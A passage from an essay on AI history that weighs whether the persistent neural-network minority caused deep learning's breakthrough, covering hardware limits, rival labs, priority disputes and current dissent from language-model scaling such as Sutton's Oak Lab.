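The researchers who kept working on neural networks without being able to run that test are the heroes of the heterodoxy lesson. Written out as an argument, the lesson has three parts:

1. Most AI researchers were wrong to dismiss neural networks.
2. The minority who persisted brought the breakthrough about, or at least brought it forward.
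3. Fields should therefore protect minorities like this one.

One success isn't enough to justify the recommendation, because a funder also has to consider the unpopular programmes that failed. And if either claim about the past is false, the story of neural networks doesn't support the recommendation at all.

Few people state the whole argument. Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story*, a promotional article about the region's AI industry, comes closest. It attributes Toronto's place in AI to a Canadian strategy to "protect curiosity-driven research, even when it went against prevailing trends". Official honours support only parts of the argument. The Turing Award citation mentions the commitment of a small group. The Nobel citation, as quoted in Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), is for "foundational discoveries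 and inventions" and does not mention persistence. The Golden Goose Award went to work that was hardly neglected, since it had federal grants at the time.

Toronto Global quotes Graeme Hirst, a computer scientist who was Hinton's colleague, remembering him as "surprisingly dogged in working against the majority view". The article places this in 1987, but 1,500 people went to a conference on neural networks in San Diego that year, so the majority Hirst meant was presumably the one in AI departments. The article also says that CIFAR's first programme, on AI and robotics, brought Hinton to Toronto along with Raymond Reiter and Hector Levesque, who thought that AI should be built on logic. CIFAR was therefore hiring strong researchers from both camps in the 1980s, and did not back neural networks specifically until 2004.

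### Wrong, or only unlucky

The dismissal of neural networks was never total. According to Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark still listed connectionism as one of three main approaches to AI, beside symbolic AI and artificial life (the simulation of evolving or embodied creatures). Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, observes that the neural network research community "silently disappeared" after 1990, without a famous critique or a quarrel like the one over *Perceptrons*.

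Whether the people who left made a mistake depends on what they could have known. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern Branwen asks whether he and everyone else who ignored connectionism were "wrong, or just unlucky". Someone who turns down an even-money bet that a die will land on six has judged well, even if the die then lands on six.

Some of those who gave up on neural networks had tried them first, including two whose recollections Liu reprints. Minsky decided after his early experiments that a network able to picture things to itself might need millions of neurons, and he could not afford to build one. Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, heard Hinton speak at Berkeley in about 1981 and then wrote a network from scratch with his fellow students. It learned to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on, and then something a little harder. When they gave it a real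 problem, it ran overnight and through the next day without settling on an answer, so they went back to knowledge-based systems. Norvig thinks a modern computer would have needed about five seconds, but in 1981 the students had no way to tell whether the method didn't work or was just too slow.

Researchers also had a mathematical reason to doubt deep networks. Backpropagation finds the slope for an early weight by multiplying together a factor for each layer between that weight and the output. If each factor is about a quarter, the slope eight layers back shrinks to (1/4)⁸, or about one part in 65,000, and the early layers hardly learn. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) cites this problem, which Sepp Hochreiter had analysed in 1991, and a 2006 paper by Bengio and others in which deep networks did not seem to work better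 than shallow ones. These findings help explain why nobody had published results for very large, plain networks.

Cireşan and colleagues worked with Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. They suspected that such networks only needed more training. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They used ordinary backpropagation, without convolution, on one graphics card. A program distorted the training images slightly differently on every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

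| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Error on the test images | Hours on the graphics card | Approximate days on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 | 39 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 | 74 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 | 111 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 | 191 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 107.7 | 180 |

The last column is an estimate that multiplies the hours by 40, because Cireşan and colleagues found that the card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as a processor. Their best network took less than five days to train, and would have taken about six months without the card. They say that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, the same run in 2005, on equipment of the same price, would have taken between five and seventeen years.

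This largely excuses the people who chose to work on something else in 1995, or even in 2005, because the decisive experiment was not yet feasible. When somebody finally ran it, the result was easy to overlook. The new network misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits and the previous record-holder had misread 39, a difference that could be luck.

Most researchers had less excuse for neglecting neural networks in 2005 than in 1995, because the networks already read digits very well. A convolutional network had set a record error rate of 0.40 per cent on MNIST in 2003, yet according to Cireşan and colleagues, the field was generally moving towards ever more complex variants of support vector machines. Liu quotes an interviewer who remembers the machine learning researcher Daphne Koller saying in about 2003 that neural networks were the best handwriting systems but were too ad hoc to be worth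 focusing on. Norvig replied that he had thought much the same. He had heard researchers discuss changing a network to handle one troublesome image, which made its success look like the result of endless tinkering. Looking back, he thinks he should have taken that success as a sign that the approach was good.

A researcher who thought in 2005 that neural networks had a one in twenty chance of coming to dominate AI was probably being reasonable. But a one in twenty chance of transforming the field is a good reason to let a few people keep working on neural networks, so a reviewer who rejected a sound paper because it used one was being unreasonable.

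### Gwern's trap

Gwern thinks the field could hardly have avoided its mistake. While compute and data are scarce, a researcher can always get a better score by building in knowledge of the task. Gwern calls this "the sweet shortcut", the reverse side of Sutton's bitter lesson. General methods therefore lose the early comparisons, as in the example of the crossing lines, and then lose students and money. With few people working on them, they improve slowly and build up a record of failure. Compute keeps getting cheaper, but nobody re-examines the rejected methods, because a forecast that they will work on the computers of 2010 or 2030 sounds like wishful thinking. This changes only when hardware is so cheap that one person with one graphics card can break records.

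A rich sponsor could in principle have made deep learning work sooner, since existing supercomputers could have run impressive networks some years earlier. But nobody knew how to set those networks up, and finding out would have taken many failed attempts on very expensive machines. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of DARPA's computing research, Gwern repeats Hinton's explanation of what was missing. Computers were thousands of times too slow, and data sets were thousands of times too small. Researchers were also making poor choices about the starting weights and the formula that turns a unit's sum into its output. Correcting these choices would have been free, but researchers couldn't run enough experiments to notice the problem.

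The history only partly fits this account. In the late 1980s, more than a thousand people worked on neural networks and DARPA ran a programme on them, but they faded anyway. If neglect had been the main obstacle, this boom should have removed it. Its failure suggests that the main obstacle was scarce compute.

People inside the trap also can't easily tell that they are in one. The symbolic camp, too, said it was short of computing power, and DARPA believed it. Gwern describes how the agency's Strategic Computing Initiative, starting in 1983, set out to build better expert systems and the machines to run them. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second. The faster machines arrived, but the expert systems could not use them. The possible combinations of rules multiplied out of control,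 and people still had to write the rules. MYCIN, a celebrated expert system of the 1970s, took twenty person-years for 475 rules.

An outsider in 1985 would have heard both camps ask for faster computers, but only one camp had a method that could use them. The outsider might have been able to tell which from a graph of performance against compute, with a line for each camp. Gwern usually trusts such graphs, but he can't remember seeing one for neural networks and wonders which camp he should have believed.

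### The hardware lottery

Gwern describes a shortage of compute in general. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that the kind of computer matters too. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. To run one layer, a computer multiplies a long list of inputs by a large table of weights. The multiplications don't depend on each other, so a suitable chip can do thousands at the same time. Ordinary processors were good at running complicated instructions one after another, and all the data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. GPUs work in parallel because displaying images requires it. Hooker contrasts Google's use of 16,000 processor cores in 2012 for a network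 that recognised cats with a project a year later, in which other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software also favoured symbolic AI. AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks. According to Hooker, neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab's toolbox appeared in the early 1990s. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but each new version was too expensive without a mass market. Video games eventually created that market, in what Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

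The idea of a lottery partly justifies the majority's view, since neural networks really were a poor choice for the machines that people had. But it also makes what the minority was right about less clear. Hardware can help an idea win as well as make it lose, and neural networks may now be dominant partly because chips are designed around them. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about chips built for Transformers, but adds that a good match between an idea and the hardware speeds up progress by concentrating effort where it produces immediate results.

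Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The answer is clearer for expert systems, which had the favoured languages, purpose-built machines and DARPA's support but still stopped improving. The hardware lottery therefore explains why neural networks took so long to succeed better than it explains why they succeeded.

### The case that it would have happened anyway

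If bad hardware held neural networks back, better hardware might have revived them no matter who was working on them. Gwern says there is "no alternate history" in which connectionism triumphs in the 1970s. If Minsky had not pointed out the weaknesses of perceptrons, someone else would have. Having convolution in the 1970s or backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because nobody could have trained a network large enough to benefit. He adds that the residual network, an important later technique that lets signals skip over layers, appeared in the 1980s to no effect and had to be reinvented in 2015. In his view, people always had enough good ideas but lacked the compute to sort them from the bad ones.

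This argument is convincing for the 1970s, and Gwern extends it to the 1980s and early 1990s. But it doesn't apply to the years when CIFAR's programme ran. By 2004 the necessary hardware was close, and it might have mattered a good deal who was ready to use it.

The main evidence against the importance of Hinton's group comes from IDSIA, in Lugano. After the digit result of March 2010, the IDSIA researchers moved on to convolutional networks. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Ciresan, Meier and colleagues reported the best published results on three standard tests, including an error of 19.51 per cent on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. (Hooker also credits this paper with a jump in performance on ImageNet, which its abstract does not mention.) Schmidhuber's page *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer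 Histological Images* lists four contests that the group's networks won before AlexNet's victory: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs that August, image segmentation in March 2012 and the detection of dividing cells in September 2012.

Schmidhuber is promoting his own laboratory, but others confirm the order of events. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, agrees that IDSIA published a year before AlexNet, and notes that other groups had trained convolutional networks on GPUs in 2006, 2009 and 2010. Early attempts were laborious because, as Cireşan and colleagues explain, programmers had to write every calculation as a graphics operation until 2007. Nvidia then released CUDA, a programming language for its cards that resembles C, and any competent programmer could try training networks on GPUs.

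It is less clear how independent the Toronto group was, but either way the field did not depend on Toronto alone. Schmidhuber writes in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google adopted IDSIA's kind of network. If Toronto did so for AlexNet, a good part of the breakthrough came from IDSIA in Lugano. If not, two groups separately reached nearly the same result within about a year, which usually means that conditions had made the discovery likely.

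A Swiss agency for technology and innovation supported IDSIA's digit work under a project called "Intelligent Fill in Form", and a company, Lifeware, also contributed. Cireşan had begun part of the work as a doctoral student in Timişoara, Romania. An applied grant for reading forms therefore helped pay for one of the earliest successes of deep learning on GPUs. Toronto Global, by contrast, credits such successes to patient support for pure curiosity.

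Two other ingredients of deep learning's success, GPUs and ImageNet, owed little to any persistent minority. Video game players paid for the development of GPUs, and Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet for all of computer vision. The ImageNet contest was open to anyone and gave a clear advantage to a method that improves with data.

Hooker describes an older case in which the minority died out. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get precise enough parts. Nobody continued his work after he died in 1871, and his ideas had no continuous influence on modern computing. Engineers worked out the same principles again in the twentieth century, once they had electronics. The break seems to have done little harm, because any followers of Babbage would have had nothing to build with before then.

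### What the persistent groups had ready

The 2012 ImageNet contest is the strongest single piece of evidence that the minority mattered, because cheap GPUs and ImageNet were not enough by themselves. The runners-up had the same photographs and could have bought the same two graphics cards that AlexNet used, but they entered a system based on hand-designed features. AlexNet came from Hinton's group, one of the few where students routinely learned to train deep networks.

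The skills involved were hard to learn from papers. In 1981, Norvig and his friends had no code to download and had to write everything themselves. Stories collected by Liu show that errors were also hard to detect. A neural network with a programming error usually doesn't crash. It learns to work around the error and performs slightly worse, so a beginner can't tell a mistake in the code from a weakness in the method. After a successful demonstration of their machine, Widrow's group found that about a quarter of its circuits were defective. A person who has trained hundreds of networks has a sense of how well one should perform, and a field can lose that sense when the last such person retires.

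Persistent researchers also kept up interest in the subject. In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a way to train deep networks in stages. Each layer first learned to represent unlabelled data, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* says that this "helped to arouse interest" in deep networks. Schmidhuber is usually reluctant to credit Hinton, so his acknowledgement is more convincing. IDSIA showed in 2010 that the staged method was unnecessary by setting a record without it. The method's lasting effect was to persuade people that deep networks were worth another try.

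After 2012, people who had worked with Hinton could spread the method quickly. Toronto Global names several, among them Salakhutdinov, who became a research director at Apple, and Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the lessons of history for language researchers, recommends a similar readiness. It suggests developing algorithms for new hardware before the hardware is widely available, partly because working software gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

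The IDSIA results also support the heterodoxy lesson. Schmidhuber had worked on neural networks since at least 1990, and his group had won three handwriting contests with LSTM networks in 2009. IDSIA's success shows that the Toronto group was replaceable, but IDSIA had also persisted with neural networks.

### A few years or a decade

How much the minority mattered depends on which people one imagines removing from the history. If Hinton's group and the CIFAR programme had never existed but everything else had stayed the same, the breakthrough would probably still have come, one to three years later. IDSIA was already winning contests in 2011 with networks much like AlexNet, and ImageNet was open to it.

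If everybody had given up on neural networks in the mid-1990s, the breakthrough might have come about five to ten years later than it did. The papers on backpropagation and convolution would still have been in libraries, and the leading textbook would still have had its chapter on neural networks. Newcomers could have started from these once CUDA appeared in 2007. Experienced groups took three years from then to set the digit record and five to produce AlexNet. If newcomers had needed twice as long, the breakthrough would have come in about 2017. If they had also needed several years to become interested, it might have come in the early 2020s.

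These figures are guesses from a handful of dates, and there are good reasons to move them in either direction. Falling prices would have shortened the delay. At the growth rate that Cireşan and colleagues give, the same experiment becomes 10 to 30 times cheaper every five years, so more people could have stumbled on the result. But the delay could also have been longer, because researchers might have been content with support vector machines for a long time. Success on ImageNet also required someone to spend months on an approach that colleagues considered a dead end, and there was no guarantee that anyone would do so by a given date.

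A later breakthrough would not necessarily have delayed today's AI by the same number of years. People who discovered deep learning in 2020 would have started with much faster chips and far more data, and could have repeated some of the progress of the 2010s quickly. They could not have skipped all of it, because chip makers began designing for neural networks only after the networks had commercial uses.

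The effect of hardware can be measured on the same scale. If computing power per euro grows 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, a 40-fold speed-up equals five to eight years of ordinary progress. On these rough numbers, the coincidence that video games needed the right kind of chip brought deep learning forward by about as much as the whole community of persistent researchers did, and by more than any single laboratory did.

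### Schmidhuber's complaint

Schmidhuber agrees that a neglected minority was right about neural networks, but says the prizes went to the wrong people. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) gives his own history of the field. In March 2025 he called Hopfield and Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to Bradford (2025), *IAIFI Research Panel*, a mailing-list announcement of a discussion about the prize.

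Schmidhuber's case rests on dates. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, published a method for training networks with several layers in 1965, four years before *Perceptrons*. Their method added one layer at a time, fitted each layer to the data by regression, and used held-out data to remove superfluous units. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In Japan, Shun-Ichi Amari trained networks with hidden layers in 1967 and 1968, when compute was, by Schmidhuber's estimate, billions of times more expensive than it is now. In 1972 Amari published a network that stores patterns and recalls them from similar ones, ten years before Hopfield's. Seppo Linnainmaa published the backward sweep central to backpropagation in 1970.

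Schmidhuber also says his own laboratory was neglected. In *Deep Learning* (2020) he dates many of the ideas behind modern AI to his group's work in Munich in 1990 and 1991, when "few people were interested". *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* describes Hinton, LeCun and Bengio as "three CIFAR-funded collaborators" who cite each other heavily and ignore the pioneers.

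Others have claims too. Stephen Grossberg, who has modelled neural networks since 1957, writes in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that he was too busy building a research community to fight for recognition. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, defends the priority of Paul Werbos, who applied backpropagation to neural networks before Rumelhart's group did. Marcus says that Werbos was simply poor at marketing his work.

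Anyone can check the publication dates, which support Schmidhuber on several points. They don't establish plagiarism, since people often make the same discovery independently, and he allows that some of the copying may have been unintentional. He also treats the first publication of an idea as nearly all that matters. McClelland defended his colleagues by saying that their demonstrations made people take notice. Those demonstrations were evidently needed, since researchers in the field had overlooked the method for sixteen years.

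The dispute shows that there was no single heterodox minority to protect. Researchers in Toronto, Lugano, Boston and Tokyo worked on different kinds of network with funding from different sources. They were right that neural networks would succeed but often wrong about which kind. Schmidhuber points out that the Hopfield network and Hinton's Boltzmann machine, the work cited for the Nobel Prize, play little part in modern AI. A funder who chose one group in 1985 for its particular design could easily have backed a network that did not succeed, even though the field did.

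The dispute also bears on whether protection was necessary. If Hinton and his colleagues independently rediscovered the ideas of the 1960s, those ideas came back without anyone having protected Ivakhnenko or Amari, and might have come back again without CIFAR. If they took the ideas from earlier work, persistence did matter, but the popular story leaves out some of the people whose persistence mattered most.

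## Whether the two lessons conflict

A person can accept both lessons, because the scaling lesson is about which methods succeed and the heterodoxy lesson is about how a field should treat people who disagree with the majority. The history of neural networks fits both, since the minority that succeeded had pursued a general method.

Sutton's explanation even gives a reason to protect minority research groups, since people who work on a general method may look like failures for years before it succeeds. But this reason only applies to groups whose methods would improve with more compute, not to a group that wants to write more rules by hand. So the two lessons can still lead to different advice about which minorities to protect and how many people should work on something other than the method that currently scales best.

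### When belief in scale was heterodox

The idea that neural networks mainly needed to be bigger was once an outsiders' view. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that everyone who really believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fit in a moderate-sized conference room, and that three of them were founding DeepMind. He names a few people who foresaw what large networks would do, including Schmidhuber, Sutskever and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and says the rest of the field dismissed them as deluded fanatics. Moravec reasoned from the price of computers, predicting in 1998 that affordable machines would match the brains of lizards and mice in the 2010s and the human brain in the 2020s.

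Gwern was writing about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built in that ability. Gwern had thought the gains from size were already shrinking. He also admits that the scaling camp's claims seemed like numerology to him when he first became interested in AI in 2004.

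Gwern thinks Google's laboratories didn't build such a model earlier mainly because they didn't believe in the idea. He puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which Google could easily have paid. DeepMind expected to reproduce the abilities of a mammalian brain one module at a time, and to need a new algorithm for each. OpenAI had less money but was willing to take the risk. Five months after GPT-3 was announced, Gwern knew of no similar model more than about a tenth its size.

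The episode fits both lessons, since a few believers tested a general method that richer organisations had neglected. But the believers' foresight was limited, and Gwern knows of nobody who predicted in numbers when the new abilities would appear. His own forecast was poor too. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophies, let alone start an arms race, but within a few years the largest AI companies were competing to build bigger models.

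Neural networks went from unpopular to dominant, so the heterodoxy lesson now supports funding their rivals. A funder who followed it in 2005 would have set aside some money for neural networks, and in 2026 would set some aside for people who think language models are the wrong approach. A funder who followed the scaling lesson would have backed neural networks in both years.

### Eight cases

The table sorts eight lines of work by whether most AI researchers favoured them at the time and whether they improved with compute.

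| | Improves with compute | Improves little with compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Unpopular at the time** | Brute-force chess search (1970s); statistical speech recognition (1970s); connectionism (1970s and about 2000); continual reinforcement learning (now, unproven) | Cyc (since the 1990s) |
| **Popular at the time** | Language models (now) | Expert systems (1980s); hand-designed vision features (2000s) |

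Some of these placements are debatable. Brute-force search was unpopular with researchers who wanted programs to understand chess, but most people who built chess programs to win tournaments had adopted it long before Deep Blue. Connectionism would belong in the bottom row during its boom in the late 1980s. Statistical speech recognition began as an outsiders' approach and then took over. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's work on it, is remembered for the quip "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up," which *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) repeats on a slide.

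Cyc is a clear example of the approach Sutton warned against. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense, and his staff spent decades writing everyday facts in a logical language. American computer companies backed the project generously at first, but most AI researchers later lost interest. A faster computer could draw conclusions from Cyc's facts more quickly, but people still had to write the facts.

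In continual reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error throughout its working life, instead of in a training phase that ends before people use it. Sutton has devoted his late career to it. He believes it will improve with compute more than any other entry in the table, but nobody has yet shown this on a large scale.

### Where the advice differs

In half of the table, the two lessons lead to the same decision. Connectionism in 2000 deserved support both because it could use more compute and because few people were working on it. Expert systems in 1985 needed no extra support, since they had plenty of money and faster machines did little for them.

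The two lessons conflict over Cyc. The scaling lesson implies closing it and moving the staff to something that can use the next generation of chips, while the heterodoxy lesson implies keeping a small group going, because the majority has been wrong before. The best argument for keeping the group is that researchers can misjudge whether a method will benefit from more compute. Go programs made poor use of faster chips until someone invented Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and before then their approach might have seemed as unable to scale as Cyc's.

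It also matters why a method has stopped improving. The network that Norvig tried in 1981 needed more calculation, which was bound to get cheaper, whereas Cyc needed more hours of skilled human work, which was not. An outsider could have seen this difference in 1985 without a graph of performance against compute, so the success of neural networks is only weak evidence for protecting Cyc. The evidence would be stronger if a program learned to write reliable facts by itself, because labour would no longer be the bottleneck. Research that aims at a theorem or a definition doesn't fit the table, since it produces no score that could rise with compute, and the bitter lesson gives little reason to favour or oppose it.

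The disagreement about language models is over how many researchers should work on them. The scaling lesson supports assigning most researchers to them, since each increase in compute brings a fairly dependable gain. The heterodoxy lesson supports having some researchers work on alternatives, in case the gains stop or something better is possible. Hardly anyone thinks nobody should work on alternatives, but Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks far too few people do.

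### Sutton against language models

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was an open question whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of compute, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The amount of such text is limited. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, and says this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

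Sutton also thinks that language models learn the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from its rewards whether it did well. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, which Sutton doesn't count as a goal because predicting text doesn't change the world. The model's weights stay fixed after release, so it can't learn lasting lessons from its work. He regards the ability to keep learning as the core of intelligence and language as a thin layer on top. He says that understanding a squirrel would get a researcher almost all the way to understanding a human.

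Patel suggested a compromise in which a model first learns from human text and then from experience. Companies already do some of this by rewarding language models for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Sutton replied that nothing in principle rules out starting with human knowledge, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because people get locked into their approach.

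The history of Go suggests that "always" is too strong. AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it played against itself, and it beat Lee Sedol. Less than two years later DeepMind had AlphaZero, which used no human games and played better still. Sutton is right that the program without human knowledge won in the end. But the human games helped DeepMind get its first success, and the company was still able to discard them soon afterwards.

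Another objection is that imitating human text saves a huge amount of compute. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, agrees with Sutton that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but argues that a machine that ignored everything people already know would in effect have to run evolution again. This objection is strongest in the near term, while there is still useful text to learn from.

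Sutton told Patel that he was content to be out of step with his field for "perhaps decades", since he had occasionally been proved right before. His record is a good reason to hear him out, but it is weaker evidence that he is right about language models, because he also said he was surprised by how well neural networks worked on language.

Sutton treats the bitter lesson as a pattern whose causes could change, though many of his readers treat it as a law. Patel asked him whether it would still hold once AI systems could do AI research. The lesson depends on human researchers being scarce while compute gets cheaper. If millions of artificial researchers ran on the same chips, the supply of careful hand-design would grow along with compute, and building in knowledge might become worthwhile after all. Sutton doubted that the scenario made sense, but said the lesson was an observation about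 70 years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

### Oak Lab

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start a company, Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". He had already presented his alternative, an architecture called OaK ("options and knowledge"), in a talk whose abstract appears in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). According to the abstract, AI has "lost its way" as it has become a huge industry.

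One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. When a network trains on a single new example, backpropagation changes weights all over the network and can damage what it learned earlier. In ordinary backpropagation, one number η sets the size of the step for every weight. OaK would give each weight *wᵢ* a step size of its own:

Δ*wᵢ* = −*ηᵢ* ∂*E*/∂*wᵢ*

The system would also learn the values of *ηᵢ*. Most of them would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that ought to change. A second problem is that a network's weights start out random and lose this variety as it trains. Sutton's group has published an algorithm, continual backprop, that keeps adding units with random weights so that the network can keep learning.

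In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said that results on the new path would almost certainly get worse before they got better. He thinks the big laboratories can't follow it because they are "so locked into a product". This is Gwern's trap again, except that this time the early leader is a method that does improve with compute. Sutton denied being a contrarian: "I'm not weird. The field is weird." He also mentioned that he had talked that day with his hosts at Sequoia, an investment firm, about investing, so he and Javed had reason to sound confident.

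Oak Lab says it wants to build a system with a trillion parameters that learns continually on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton replies that if computers become twice as efficient every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so Oak Lab would need a method that could run such a system on 2,000 watts now. Like his 2019 essay, this calculation relies on computing becoming cheaper, not on spending more.

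The evidence for OaK is thin so far. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton told an MIT audience he couldn't show large-scale examples of it because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet. Language models have improved fairly steadily over a vast range of compute. Someone who had read only Sutton's 2019 essay and then looked at the results available in 2026 would probably choose language models over his programme.

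### Whose knowledge counts

Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, agrees with Sutton that language models depend on human knowledge, but she draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In the article behind her slides, Rogers points out that the 2019 essay was about knowledge that researchers build into their programs, which left a loophole for knowledge that comes from training data. OpenAI's models, for example, learned English grammar from sentences written by millions of people, not from rules written down by anyone at OpenAI.

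She thinks chess and Go misled readers of the essay. A Go program can generate unlimited games and select which positions to explore, and the rules never change. By contrast, people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. In her view, text generated by a model doesn't solve the problem, because the model also learned from people. It could produce more examples of what a summary looks like, but it couldn't supply the facts that belong in one.

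Rogers also sees hand-design returning in the choice of data. Developers now compare mixtures of training text and keep those that raise scores on particular tests. In her view, they have merely replaced writing hundreds of patterns by hand with collecting hundreds of examples of each. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, similarly says AI companies have spent billions of dollars on doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and example answers, "like a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era".

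The comparison holds for human effort, but language models still belong in the left-hand column of the table because a larger model usually learns more from the same text, whereas more compute added nothing to an expert system's knowledge. Rogers shows that language models need a growing supply of human work as well as compute, so they support a weaker version of the scaling lesson than their admirers suppose.

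Sutton would respond by having systems learn from experience instead of human text. Rogers objects that learning by trial and error among real people harms some of them. If a company let its customer service program learn on the job, for example, customers would suffer from its mistakes. She also thinks that a system must depend on people to some extent when it has to model human knowledge. It could not learn through self-play what people in a particular town call a bread roll. She proposes finding out whose writing contributed to a model's abilities and rewarding those people so that they keep writing.

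### The other dissenters

Several other dissenters helped to create deep learning. Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, and Gwern lists him among the few who foresaw the benefits of scale. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that roughly 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, chiefly because models generalise far worse than people do. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

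Sutskever thinks scaling became popular with companies partly because it was a low-risk investment. Companies could be fairly sure that buying more chips and data would give them a better model, but they had no such assurance when they paid researchers to look for new ideas. As a result, he said, scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone started doing the same thing. He also said that the people with good ideas in the 1990s had lacked the computers to prove them. Compute is no longer so scarce. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. If he is right, small groups can now test unpopular ideas that their predecessors could not.

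Sutskever's account of what keeps a researcher going is less reassuring. When an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug, and he says that a prior conviction about how things must work "sustains you when the experiments contradict you". The people who persisted with neural networks needed such a conviction, but so did everyone who spent a career on an idea that never worked.

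Yann LeCun, a former Meta executive (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events*, 2026), has also broken with the majority. The Tech reports that he has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that uses methods other than language models. Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, has co-founded Adaption Labs to build systems that adapt more cheaply. Fortune (2026) lists it among new companies working on continual learning, along with those of Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and David Silver, formerly of DeepMind. According to Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, even Gwern now has a theory of why language models lack truly flexible intelligence.

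These people hold a minority view, but they are well funded. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, whereas CIFAR's programme gave the neural network researchers of 2004 roughly a million dollars a year. Investors will evidently fund dissent from famous people if it might lead to a product. These investors also have a reason to want each founder to claim that the current approach is about to stall, and Sutskever has declined to describe his alternative publicly.

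### The success of language models

The dissenters have to explain why language models do so well. In his interview with Sutton, Patel pointed out that the models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, are more contentious. Rogers objects that OpenAI had exclusive access to the test's data when it got its results, and that the test's creators had not disclosed this. Google's Gemini 3 has reportedly done better since, without such access, but Rogers would not take any closed system's reported score on trust.

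Sutton told Patel that mathematics was an exception, since a program can work out what follows from a mathematical step without observing the world. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he has also claimed generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery. Success in mathematics doesn't refute that claim for the rest of science, where the evidence has to come from experiments.

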